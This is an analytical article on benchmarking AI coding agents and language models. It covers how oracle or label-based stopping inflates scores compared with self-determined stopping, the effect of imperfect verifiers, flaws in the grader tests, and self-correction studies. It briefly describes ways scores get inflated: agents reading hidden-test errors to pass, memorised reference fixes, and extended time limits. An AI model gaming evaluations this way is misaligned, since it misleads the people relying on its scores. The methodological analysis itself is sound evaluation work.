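Harbor, a related framework, uses "oracle" in a different sense. The "Oracle agent" described in its *Task Structure* runs the reference solution so that the task's creator can check that the task works.

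Time limits also determine when a run ends. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a result to Terminal-Bench that would have topped its leaderboard. The company had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allow five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the organisers removed the score because the extra time made the tasks easier. When the agent was rerun with the correct limits, it still took first place. A longer time limit can make two scores as hard to compare as an oracle can, although it is not itself an oracle.

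Aider's polyglot benchmark lets the agent see the results of the grading tests. It has 225 programming exercises in six languages from the teaching website Exercism. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the model gets two attempts at each exercise. If the first fails, the model receives the test errors, an instruction to fix the code, and the assurance that "The tests are correct, don't try and change them." The main score is the share of exercises solved after the second attempt.

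This gives the model more information than a verdict alone, because the errors can show what went wrong. It is still a reasonable evaluation for someone who already has good tests and wants code that passes them, and Epoch AI says that the benchmark measures how well models correct their mistakes. The score is a poor guide to how often a model's first answer is right. Aider reported that, on an older version with 133 exercises, Claude 3 Opus scored 68.4% with two tries, the highest score at that time, but with one try it was only comparable to the then-latest GPT-4 Turbo.

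UK AISI argues that multiple attempts often model real work well, since an engineer can try several fixes and use tests to check whether each one worked. The comparison holds if the engineer has the same tests as the benchmark. But the software sends each submission to the task's main scorer, which in many benchmarks includes tests an engineer wouldn't have. Evaluators can also write their own message for wrong answers, so the feedback can range from a bare verdict to a detailed list of errors.

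ProcArena gives an agent plenty of feedback without an oracle. Its interactive tasks leave out details or contain contradictions. The agent can question a simulated user, inspect the database, compile its code and try it out in a scratch area. A question to the user uses two units of a limited budget, a trial run one unit and a compilation half a unit. Submitting uses none, but ends the episode and returns no information about accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that this stops the agent from refining its code against the "hidden oracle".

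The simulated user is the one doubtful part of the design, because it uses a description of the reference program's behavior to answer questions that the researchers didn't anticipate. Real users know what they want, but they may not have decided how every unusual case should work. Still, the simulated user answers questions about the task and doesn't evaluate the agent's code.

### The argument against oracle scores

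The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benchmark score should predict how well an agent will do in use.
2. In use, nobody gives the agent the ground truth before it hands in its work.
3. An oracle score includes correct answers that the agent could not have recognised as correct.
4. An oracle score therefore overstates how well the agent will do in use.

The first premise isn't true of every evaluation. Yang and colleagues built Try Again to find out how well models correct errors when they get feedback, so it has to provide feedback. Other evaluators want an upper limit on what a model can do. If they need to know whether a model could break into a system at all, underestimating it may be more dangerous than overestimating it.

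Both purposes are legitimate, but they limit which conclusions the score can support. A score for error correction should be compared only with other error-correction scores. An upper limit is useful if readers know that it is one, but it applies only to the agent and prompt that produced it. Neither kind of score belongs in a general ranking of coding agents.

One objection to the second premise is that some fields have a reliable checker, as with formal proofs. The argument doesn't apply to those fields, and the criterion already makes an exception for them.

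The other objection is that people rarely leave an agent to work entirely alone. Aider's developers wrote in 2024 that it was probably unwise, or at least very inefficient, to let any agent work on a codebase unsupervised. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the research organisation METR, similarly notes that the models in its study had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. A benchmark without feedback could therefore understate what an agent can do with a helpful reviewer.

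But a reviewer's comments, unlike the ground truth, can be wrong or inconsistent. When METR asked maintainers, the people who run a software project, to review human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. Reviews also take up a person's time, and they usually arrive after the agent has decided that its work is good enough to show. An evaluator who wants to predict how an agent performs under supervision could simulate an imperfect reviewer and count the time each review takes, because exact grader verdicts that take no one's time are a poor substitute for human review.

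The third premise is true but may apply to few episodes. In the SWE-bench runs that Cim, Topcu and Kandemir studied, agents seldom lost a correct patch, so a harness that stopped them at the right moment would have prevented only a few failures.

However, the premise leaves out that an oracle also exposes wrong work the agent would otherwise have submitted, and lets the agent continue. This may help much more than protecting answers that are already correct. Kamoi and colleagues concluded from research up to May 2024 that models could improve their answers when they had reliable feedback, but struggled to produce such feedback themselves. An oracle supplies this feedback. Newer models may need it less, which is a reason to measure the effect for each model.

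The conclusion is most certain when the oracle stops the run without showing the agent any feedback, because the agent behaves as it would alone until the harness ends the run. Visible feedback can change the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that expects a verdict may guess early and skip its own tests, which in rare cases could leave it worse off.

### Errors in the grader

A grader is a program that people wrote to approximate the truth, but the argument relies on its verdict being true. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had already checked for quality. It chose tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one.

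They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and so rejected other code that worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. OpenAI had picked difficult tasks, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the flawed tasks they found, about 82, already make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

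One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the bug report. A programmer could fix the problem completely and still fail the tests because they gave the function a different name.

A flaw like this affects the two stopping rules differently. An agent without oracle feedback submits its good fix and fails. An agent that can see the test output can read the missing name in the error message, rename its function and pass, although its fix is no better. If the harness hides the output but continues the run until the tests pass, the agent may keep changing code that a user would have accepted. Part of the gap between an oracle score and a self-stopped score can therefore come from bad tests rather than the agent's judgement.

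METR's study suggests that automatic tests may wrongly reject patches less often than OpenAI's figure implies. Maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. The two results are compatible because OpenAI concentrated on tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's sample is also small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

METR found many more errors in the other direction. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI models and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were with human work. Some rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. An oracle that stops an agent at the first patch to pass the hidden tests will often stop it before the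 work is ready to use.

A model may have memorized the answer to a task even when the tests are hidden. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the reference fix doesn't need an oracle, so its score can overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar code, even when the agent decides for itself when to stop.

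## How much a ground-truth stop signal can add to a score

A grader that ends a run as soon as an attempt is correct can raise an agent's score by more than 30 percentage points, or not at all. The amount depends on how often the agent's attempts are correct, how well it judges them, and whether its successes are concentrated on a few tasks. A simple probability model, illustrated here with invented numbers, shows how these factors interact.

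### What ground truth gives an agent

An oracle setting can help an agent in three ways. It can end the run at the right moment, so the agent neither submits wrong work nor keeps working on a solution that is already correct. It can protect a correct solution from later changes. If it shows a graded reward, the agent can also see which changes improve its solution.

A harness could provide any of these without the others. If it only sent wrong submissions back, an agent could still ruin a correct answer before submitting. If it only saved every version and counted the best one, an agent could still give up too early. Oracle stopping protects against both problems, even if the agent never sees a verdict.

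A graded reward can help even more than a pass/fail verdict. Suppose a program has three settings with ten possible values each, and only one combination works. An agent that gets only a pass/fail verdict and tries combinations one by one needs about 500 attempts on average. If the reward is the fraction of settings that are correct, the agent can change one setting at a time and see whether the reward changes, so it never needs more than 28 attempts.

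The advantage from a graded reward is harder to calculate because the reward leads the agent to make better attempts, while stopping and protection act on attempts it would have made anyway. The calculations below leave the reward out and assume a hidden grader that only ends the run.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Suppose an agent with a fixed policy and a limit of $n$ turns would keep working to the limit if nobody accepted its submission. Let $T$ be the turn whose work the agent submits, and $O$ and $S$ again be the success rates under oracle stopping and self-determined stopping.

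The two rules disagree only when the agent submits wrong work but has correct work at some other turn. That turn comes either before $T$ or after it, so

$$O - S = P(\text{abandoned}) + P(\text{stopped too early}).$$

In an "abandoned" episode, the agent produced correct work before turn $T$ but replaced it. In a "stopped too early" episode, it had produced no correct work by turn $T$ but would have by turn $n$.

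In an ordinary log, an evaluator can find only the correct work that the agent abandoned before submitting, because the run ends at submission. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir measured this abandoned work on SWE-bench by grading every saved patch. To estimate how much correct work agents would have produced later, an evaluator has to make them continue after they submit. The evaluator can't do this only after wrong submissions, because the request to continue would then tell the agent that its submission was wrong.

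### A model with independent attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability $p$, independently of earlier attempts. The agent judges each attempt and submits the first one it accepts. It accepts correct work with probability $a$ and wrong work with probability $b$, so its false rejection rate is $1 - a$ and its false acceptance rate is $b$. If it rejects every attempt before the last, it submits the last one regardless.

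Oracle stopping fails only if all $n$ attempts are wrong:

$$O_n = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

This is the same as pass@n. The gain doesn't depend on whether $p$ reflects skill or luck, so even random guessing on a multiple-choice test scores higher with oracle stopping.

Without the oracle, each attempt before the last has three possible outcomes. The agent accepts correct work with probability $pa$, accepts wrong work with probability $(1-p)b$, and otherwise tries again, with probability

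$$c = 1 - pa - (1-p)b.$$

To submit correct work on attempt $t$, the agent must reject the previous $t-1$ attempts and then produce and accept a correct one, which has probability $c^{t-1}pa$. Adding this up over the first $n-1$ attempts gives a geometric series. With probability $c^{n-1}$ the agent rejects them all and submits the last attempt, which is correct with probability $p$. Submitted success is therefore

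$$S_n = pa\,\frac{1-c^{\,n-1}}{1-c} + p\,c^{\,n-1}.$$

For example, an agent with $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$ recognises 90% of its correct work and wrongly accepts 20% of its mistakes, so $c$ is 0.59. The table shows its success rates in percent, with gaps in percentage points calculated before rounding.

| Attempts allowed | Oracle stopping | Self-determined stopping | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
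| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 44.7 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 61.5 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 65.5 | 31.6 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 65.9 | 34.1 |

With ten attempts, the same agent scores 97.2% with the oracle and 65.5% without it. The gap grows with the number of attempts, so a benchmark that allows more attempts can exaggerate the effect of the stopping rule.

More attempts can't lift the self-determined score above 65.9%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are correct and the agent accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 140 of the 700 wrong ones. Of the 410 attempts it would submit, 270 are correct, or 65.9%. Extra attempts make it more likely that the agent eventually accepts something, but they don't make the accepted work any more reliable. After ten attempts it has already accepted something in more than 99% of runs. In general, the score approaches

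$$S_\infty = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Almost all of the 31.6-point gap comes from stopping too early. In 29.2% of episodes, the agent submits wrong work when a later attempt would have been correct. It permanently abandons correct work in only 2.4%. A log that shows few abandoned correct solutions is therefore weak evidence that an oracle would add little.

The limit also depends more on false acceptance than on false rejection. If the agent recognised all of its correct work, the limit would rise only from 65.9% to 68.2%. Halving its false acceptance rate from 20% to 10% would instead raise the limit to 79.4%. An agent that accepts correct and wrong work equally often gains nothing from extra attempts, because it chooses when to stop no better than chance.

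### Published theory on imperfect verifiers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) derives the same limit for systems that generate solutions until a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, accepts one. It shows that even with unlimited attempts, accuracy can't exceed the probability that an accepted solution is correct. For tasks of equal difficulty, that probability is $S_\infty$, with the test suite taking the place of the agent's own judgement.

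This means a weak model with unlimited attempts can score lower than a stronger model with one. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, using its original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to judge correctness. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model. For several weaker models, the solutions that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single solution from GPT-4o, so no number of retries could raise these models to GPT-4o's accuracy.

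Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a finite number of attempts. In the notation above, it is

$$\frac{pa}{1-c}\,(1-c^{\,n}).$$

This formula has the same limit but counts a run as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing, whereas under the model above the agent submits its last attempt. In the ten-attempt example, the two formulas differ by less than 0.03 points. With one attempt, the agent scores 30% if it must submit its work and 27% if it withholds work the verifier rejects. A similar loss occurred on 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt each, where discarding patches that an LLM verifier rejected lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

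The same work also shows that an imperfect verifier is nearly as good as an oracle when the number of attempts multiplied by its false acceptance rate is small, because the loss from false acceptance is at most that product. For example, an agent that accepts 1% of its wrong work can lose at most 10 percentage points this way in ten attempts.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily have a lower false acceptance rate. When Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, wrong solutions passed the original tests 1.5% of the time for the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of the time for GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-4o's wrong solutions are nearly right. But GPT-4o produces far fewer wrong solutions, so a larger share of its passing solutions are correct. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models do worse under resampling.

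A second check could help if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit for an agent that retries until its verifier accepts, then extends it to several checks per attempt. Each independent check multiplies the odds of error in accepted work by $b/a$. In the example above, requiring two acceptances would raise the limit from 65.9% to 89.7% and the average number of attempts from 2.4 to 3.7.

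But checks of the same work are seldom independent. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In a third of cases, at least six judges accepted the wrong answer. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1% for a single judge, but it also accepted 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. An agent that still misunderstands the task will probably gain just as little from rereading its code.

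The theory also explains why a high score after many retries may be weak evidence about an agent's design. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared published coding agents on HumanEval with a simple program that reran a model, up to five times, until its code passed the task's example tests. One version made the model's output slightly more random with each retry. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the best published agent, even though the published agents debugged their code, reflected on their errors or searched through alternatives. The example tests gave the program a useful stop signal, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most tasks have no reliable one.

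### Tasks of unequal difficulty

So far, every task has had the same $p$. Suppose instead that the agent solves half of the tasks with probability 0.6 per attempt and can never solve the other half. One attempt still averages 30%, but ten attempts under oracle stopping now give only about 50%. Without the oracle, the agent submits correct work on 87.1% of the solvable tasks, or 43.5% of all tasks. The gap falls from almost 32 points to about 6.

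| How the 30% average arises | One attempt | Oracle, ten attempts | Self-determined, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has $p = 0.3$ | 30% | 97.2% | 65.5% |
| Half have $p = 0.6$, half have $p = 0$ | 30% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 30% have $p = 1$, 70% have $p = 0$ | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The agent judges its work equally well in all three rows, so the average score alone isn't enough to predict how much an oracle would add. The gap depends mainly on tasks that the agent sometimes solves. The gap is 37 points on a task with $p = 0.2$ and 2 points on one with $p = 0.9$.

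For tasks of unequal difficulty, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes pass@k as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. Since $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$ (its graph bends upwards), differences in difficulty never raise pass@k above the value for equally difficult tasks with the same average. With many attempts, the hardest tasks become decisive. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the number of tasks with success probabilities close to zero determines how quickly the remaining failures disappear.

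Real results are far from what the formula predicts for equally difficult tasks. Iyengar reports success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition maths problems, 44 of which it almost never solved. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table compares pass@k with the formula's prediction.

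| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Equal-difficulty prediction | From actual results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths | 27% | 10 | 96% | 61% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 5 | 88% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 5 | 99% | 76.2% |

For DeepSWE-preview, a perfect grader that picked the best of five attempts would add 18.5 points, while the equal-difficulty formula predicts 53. The agent solved 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.5%. As always with pass@k, each attempt was a fresh run rather than another turn within the same run.

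Stronger models can also have uneven error rates. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra work through chains of arithmetic steps, its error rate varied sharply from step to step, and a single error probability didn't describe the results.

When tasks vary in difficulty, accepted work also becomes less reliable as the number of attempts grows. An agent tends to finish the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, where accepted work is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this effect based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success probability of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a probability of 0.13. The verifier accepts all correct solutions and a quarter of the wrong ones.

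With these values, the limit is 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones, or 72% overall. Calculating the limit from the average success probability of 0.56 gives 84% instead. Using an average in the formula can thus overstate the self-determined score as well as the oracle score.

If a wrong solution does harm, it can be better to stop early and submit nothing. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts for four models, assuming a wrong solution does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best number was five or fewer for every model, even though they treated computing power as free. If mistakes are harmful enough, the best number is zero. Under oracle stopping, another attempt never adds the harm of a wrong solution, because the grader accepts only correct work.

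To predict the gap for a real agent, an evaluator needs several attempts at each task and acceptance rates that can vary with task difficulty. In Iyengar's results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine judge calls instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points when there were 64 candidate answers per question. A forecast based on average acceptance rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, while one that kept the rates for each task predicted 4.6.

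### Attempts that edit earlier work

The model also treats each attempt as a fresh start, but a coding agent usually edits the code it already has. An edit can fix wrong code or break correct code, so protecting correct code from later edits becomes more valuable.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model an LLM that revises its answer a fixed number of times. It keeps a correct answer correct with probability $k$ and fixes a wrong one with probability $f$. If $A_t$ is its accuracy after $t$ revisions, then

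$$A_t = k\,A_{t-1} + f\,(1-A_{t-1}).$$

Accuracy approaches $f/(1-k+f)$, whatever its starting value. If an oracle freezes every correct answer, $k$ becomes 1 and accuracy approaches 100%:

$$A_t = 1-(1-f)^t(1-A_0).$$

The LLM never decides when to submit, so comparing these two formulas shows the effect of protecting correct answers alone. Suppose the first answer is correct 30% of the time, a revision fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time, and it spoils a correct one 10% of the time. After nine revisions, accuracy is 74.5% without protection and 97.2% with it, a difference of almost 23 points. In experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct, stopping at the first correct answer also raised accuracy well above the limit for unprotected revision.

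An agent that can decide when to stop could avoid much of this loss if it knew how likely its code was to be correct. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen et al., 2026) shows that another revision helps only if this probability is below $f/(1-k+f)$. The threshold is 75% in the example, so an agent that is 80% sure of its code should submit it, because another revision would be more likely to break the code than to fix it.

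The threshold varies greatly between settings. Wu, Shen and colleagues estimated it for a small Qwen model on school maths problems. Under favourable conditions it was about 95%, and five forced revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. With deliberately unsuitable revision prompts it was about 29%, and five revisions cut accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. An agent that was 50% sure of its answer should therefore have kept revising in the first setting and stopped in the second.

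## What happens when the correctness labels are taken away

In 2023, several studies reported that language models could find and fix mistakes in their own answers. Two of the best known, RCI and Reflexion, used labels (the correct answers stored with each question) in some of their experiments to decide which answers needed another try. When a team at Google DeepMind took the labels away, the gains disappeared and every score fell below that of the model's first answers. The team tested maths and general-knowledge questions rather than coding tasks, but it changed only the stopping rule and kept the model, prompts and questions the same. InterCode's published results don't include a comparison like this.

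### How RCI and Reflexion used correct answers

In a self-correction loop, the model answers a question, criticises its answer, and then tries to improve it, with a separate prompt for each step. The loop can then repeat. If the model gets no outside information, researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction.

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI) in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, mainly for agents that click and type on web pages. On those tasks, the RCI loop ran a fixed number of times or until the model produced an action that the computer could carry out, so stopping didn't require knowing the correct answer. They also tested RCI with gpt-3.5-turbo on eight sets of reasoning questions, where they allowed at most two loops and stopped as soon as the answer matched the ground truth.

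With this rule, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K (school maths problems) and from 64.6% to 68.1% on CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). Kim and colleagues disclosed that they had used labels, and reported a second run without them in an appendix. In that run, accuracy was 72.8% on GSM8K and 46.1% on CommonSenseQA, and RCI scored below the model's first answers on seven of the eight sets. They attributed the lower scores to the model's tendency to find fault with correct answers.

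In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short reflection on each failed attempt and reads it before the next one. The paper's question-answering and programming experiments used very different signals to detect failure.

Shinn and colleagues tested question answering on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, the program compared the answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it was right. This was an oracle setting, even though the agent never saw the correct answer. The agent retried failed questions until it had failed three times in a row. With GPT-4 and a Wikipedia search tool, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. The reflections probably helped too, because agents that retried without them didn't solve any of the questions they had failed at first.

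For programming, the agent had no access to the grader's tests, so it wrote up to six unit tests of its own and used their results to decide whether to continue. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The quality of the agent's tests explains much of the difference. Programs that passed them were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. Of the programs that failed them, 40% were actually correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP.

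### The same loop with and without labels

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the question-answering experiments with mostly the original prompts. They ran GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA and the 100 HotPotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on 200 random questions from each of the first two sets and on 100 from HotPotQA. On HotPotQA the models had to answer from memory.

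Each model could revise its answer up to twice. With labels, revision stopped at the first correct answer. Without them, the model always went through both revision rounds, although it could repeat its previous answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and questions | First answer | With labels | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
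| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

All six scores rose with labels and fell without them. Some changes were small in absolute terms. On GSM8K, GPT-4 answered four more questions out of 200 correctly with labels and 13 fewer without them. But GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA was far too large to be due to chance.

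These gaps overstate what an agent would lose without labels if it could decide for itself when to stop. Such an agent could submit its first answer, whereas Huang and colleagues made the model review every answer twice. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 47.9 points higher with labels than after two rounds without them. Revising with labels raised its score 13.9 points above that of its first answers, and revising without them lowered it by 34.0 points, a loss it could have avoided by submitting its first answers.

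### How right answers became wrong

When correctness labels are available, the loop stops once the model gives a correct answer, so the model can't then change it to a wrong one. Without labels, the model has to recognise which answers are correct, and GPT-3.5 often failed to do so. On GSM8K it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

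In one example, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5.00, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. The model correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with this answer, it invented one, claiming that the correct daily cost of $2.50 was a mistake, and changed the total to $37.50.

Accuracy fell much further on CommonSenseQA, by 37.7 points in the first round, so GPT-3.5 must have changed at least half of its correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this dataset often seem relevant to the question, so a request to reconsider can push the model towards one of them.

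### What a random guesser would score with labels

Scores with labels can also make a model look better at correcting itself than it is. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If the label shows that the first answer is wrong, four options remain, and a random guess among them is right a quarter of the time. If that guess is also wrong, a guess among the last three is right a third of the time. The second guess therefore fixes another $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{4}$ of the wrong answers, and the two guesses together fix half of them. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, the guesser would score

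$$75.8 + \frac{24.2}{2} = 87.9\%.$$

GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% with the same number of tries, less than two points above the guessing baseline. Huang and colleagues reported this baseline themselves and noted that it reaches 100% after four guesses. For GPT-4, two guesses give 91.0%, compared with the model's 85.5%. The guesser never picks the same option twice, whereas a model can repeat a wrong answer.

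The original RCI result does even worse on the same check. Two guesses would have raised accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 64.6% to 82.3%, but RCI with labels reached only 68.1%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, switching every answer labeled wrong would have given a perfect score, while RCI reached 61.8%.

Random guessing would almost never succeed on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. With labels, GPT-3.5 fixed about a third of its wrong answers there, so its revisions were better than guesses. But a model that solved the problems again from scratch would also fix some of them. The fair comparison is with two fresh attempts, as in the pass@k calculations.

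Researchers still use labels in this way, sometimes for good reasons. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tells the model when its answer is wrong to measure how well it can fix a known error. With this help, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 67% to 89% on CommonSenseQA using a standard method, and to 94% using the paper's own. If the model had instead guessed at random among the untried options after a wrong first answer, it would have reached 83.5% with two guesses and 91.8% with three, so the results are hard to judge without knowing how many tries it had. A majority vote over ten separate answers, which needs no labels, scored 75%. Kamoi and colleagues found that many self-correction studies leave out strong comparisons of this kind.

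### Would other prompts or tasks have helped?

One objection to the 2023 experiment is that its prompt asked the model to find problems, which suggests there are some. The effect of this wording also depended on the model. Huang and colleagues avoided an earlier version of GPT-3.5 because, with RCI's prompt, it almost always judged its first answer correct. They tried other prompts on GSM8K and still found no improvement. They also argued that searching for a prompt that works on a benchmark brings in outside feedback, because the researcher needs the labels to know which prompt works.

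In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect of wording more thoroughly. Eleven models revised the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, under five different instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, but it fell least under a neutral instruction. Stronger encouragement to switch made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The wording can therefore explain some of the accuracy lost in 2023, but a neutral prompt would not necessarily have produced a gain.

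The results also depend on the prompt for the first answer. An earlier study reported that self-correction improved results when a model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original instruction didn't clearly require all of the concepts. When they added this requirement, the first answers scored higher than the earlier study's corrected ones, and self-correction then lowered the score.

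A more serious objection for coding is that a coding agent gets execution feedback, whereas a model answering GSM8K or CommonSenseQA questions has nothing to run. Huang and colleagues accepted this point and recommended using such feedback wherever it is available.

Reflexion tested GPT-4 on 50 difficult Rust problems. The model solved 60% on the first try and 68% when it used its own tests and written reflections. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the reflections, it solved 52%. They concluded that without tests the agent couldn't tell whether its program was correct, so it kept editing working code. Both results differ from the first-try score by only four problems, which is too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

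Later results point the same way. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) tested RCI without external tools on HumanEval, and average accuracy across models fell from 72.7% to 67.5%. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models turn reasoning problems into logic programs that a solver can run. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. The two papers used different tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of running the code. How well coding agents use execution output to decide when they have finished is a separate question.

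### Results from newer models

The 2023 finding that the reported gains depended on labels still holds. The broader claim in the paper's title, that language models cannot correct their own reasoning, is no longer true in general. Some newer models improve substantially without labels when answers are easy to check. On other questions, the gains are smaller and less reliable, and many models still lose accuracy.

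Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested this on several kinds of task. One was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a list of logical conditions holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Another task used multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. The "Gemini Pro" row shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE. Scores are in percent.

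| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | HLE, first answer | HLE, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

On SAT, revision turned correct answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of all problems. On HLE, the overall gains were small, but many answers switched between correct and wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of the questions correctly, then changed more than three-quarters of those answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it found slightly more new correct answers, by chance or by reasoning, than it lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27% of its correct answers. Neither model could reliably identify which of its answers to keep, which was also the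 problem in 2023.

Zhang's main experiment covered 29 models with downloadable weights, including some trained for long step-by-step reasoning. Each model revised its answers once, without labels. Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of 82 tests: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

The largest gains in such studies call for some caution. In Zhang's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but the same model's first answers scored 81.6% when Tie and colleagues tested it on a sample of about 100 problems. The low starting score suggests that many first answers in Zhang's run failed because of something other than poor reasoning, such as the answer format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that format fixes can be mistaken for self-correction in small and medium-sized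 models.

Tie and colleagues' results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, have a similar problem. Averaged over their models, the Self-Refine method raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing, since GPQA questions normally have four options.

### Why strong models have less to gain

A model that rarely makes mistakes has few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones to spoil, so its accuracy can easily be above the break-even level described in the previous section, where another revision lowers the score. GPT-4 scored 95.5% on GSM8K, so even a revision that fixed half of its wrong answers would lower its score if it spoiled more than 2.4% of the correct ones.

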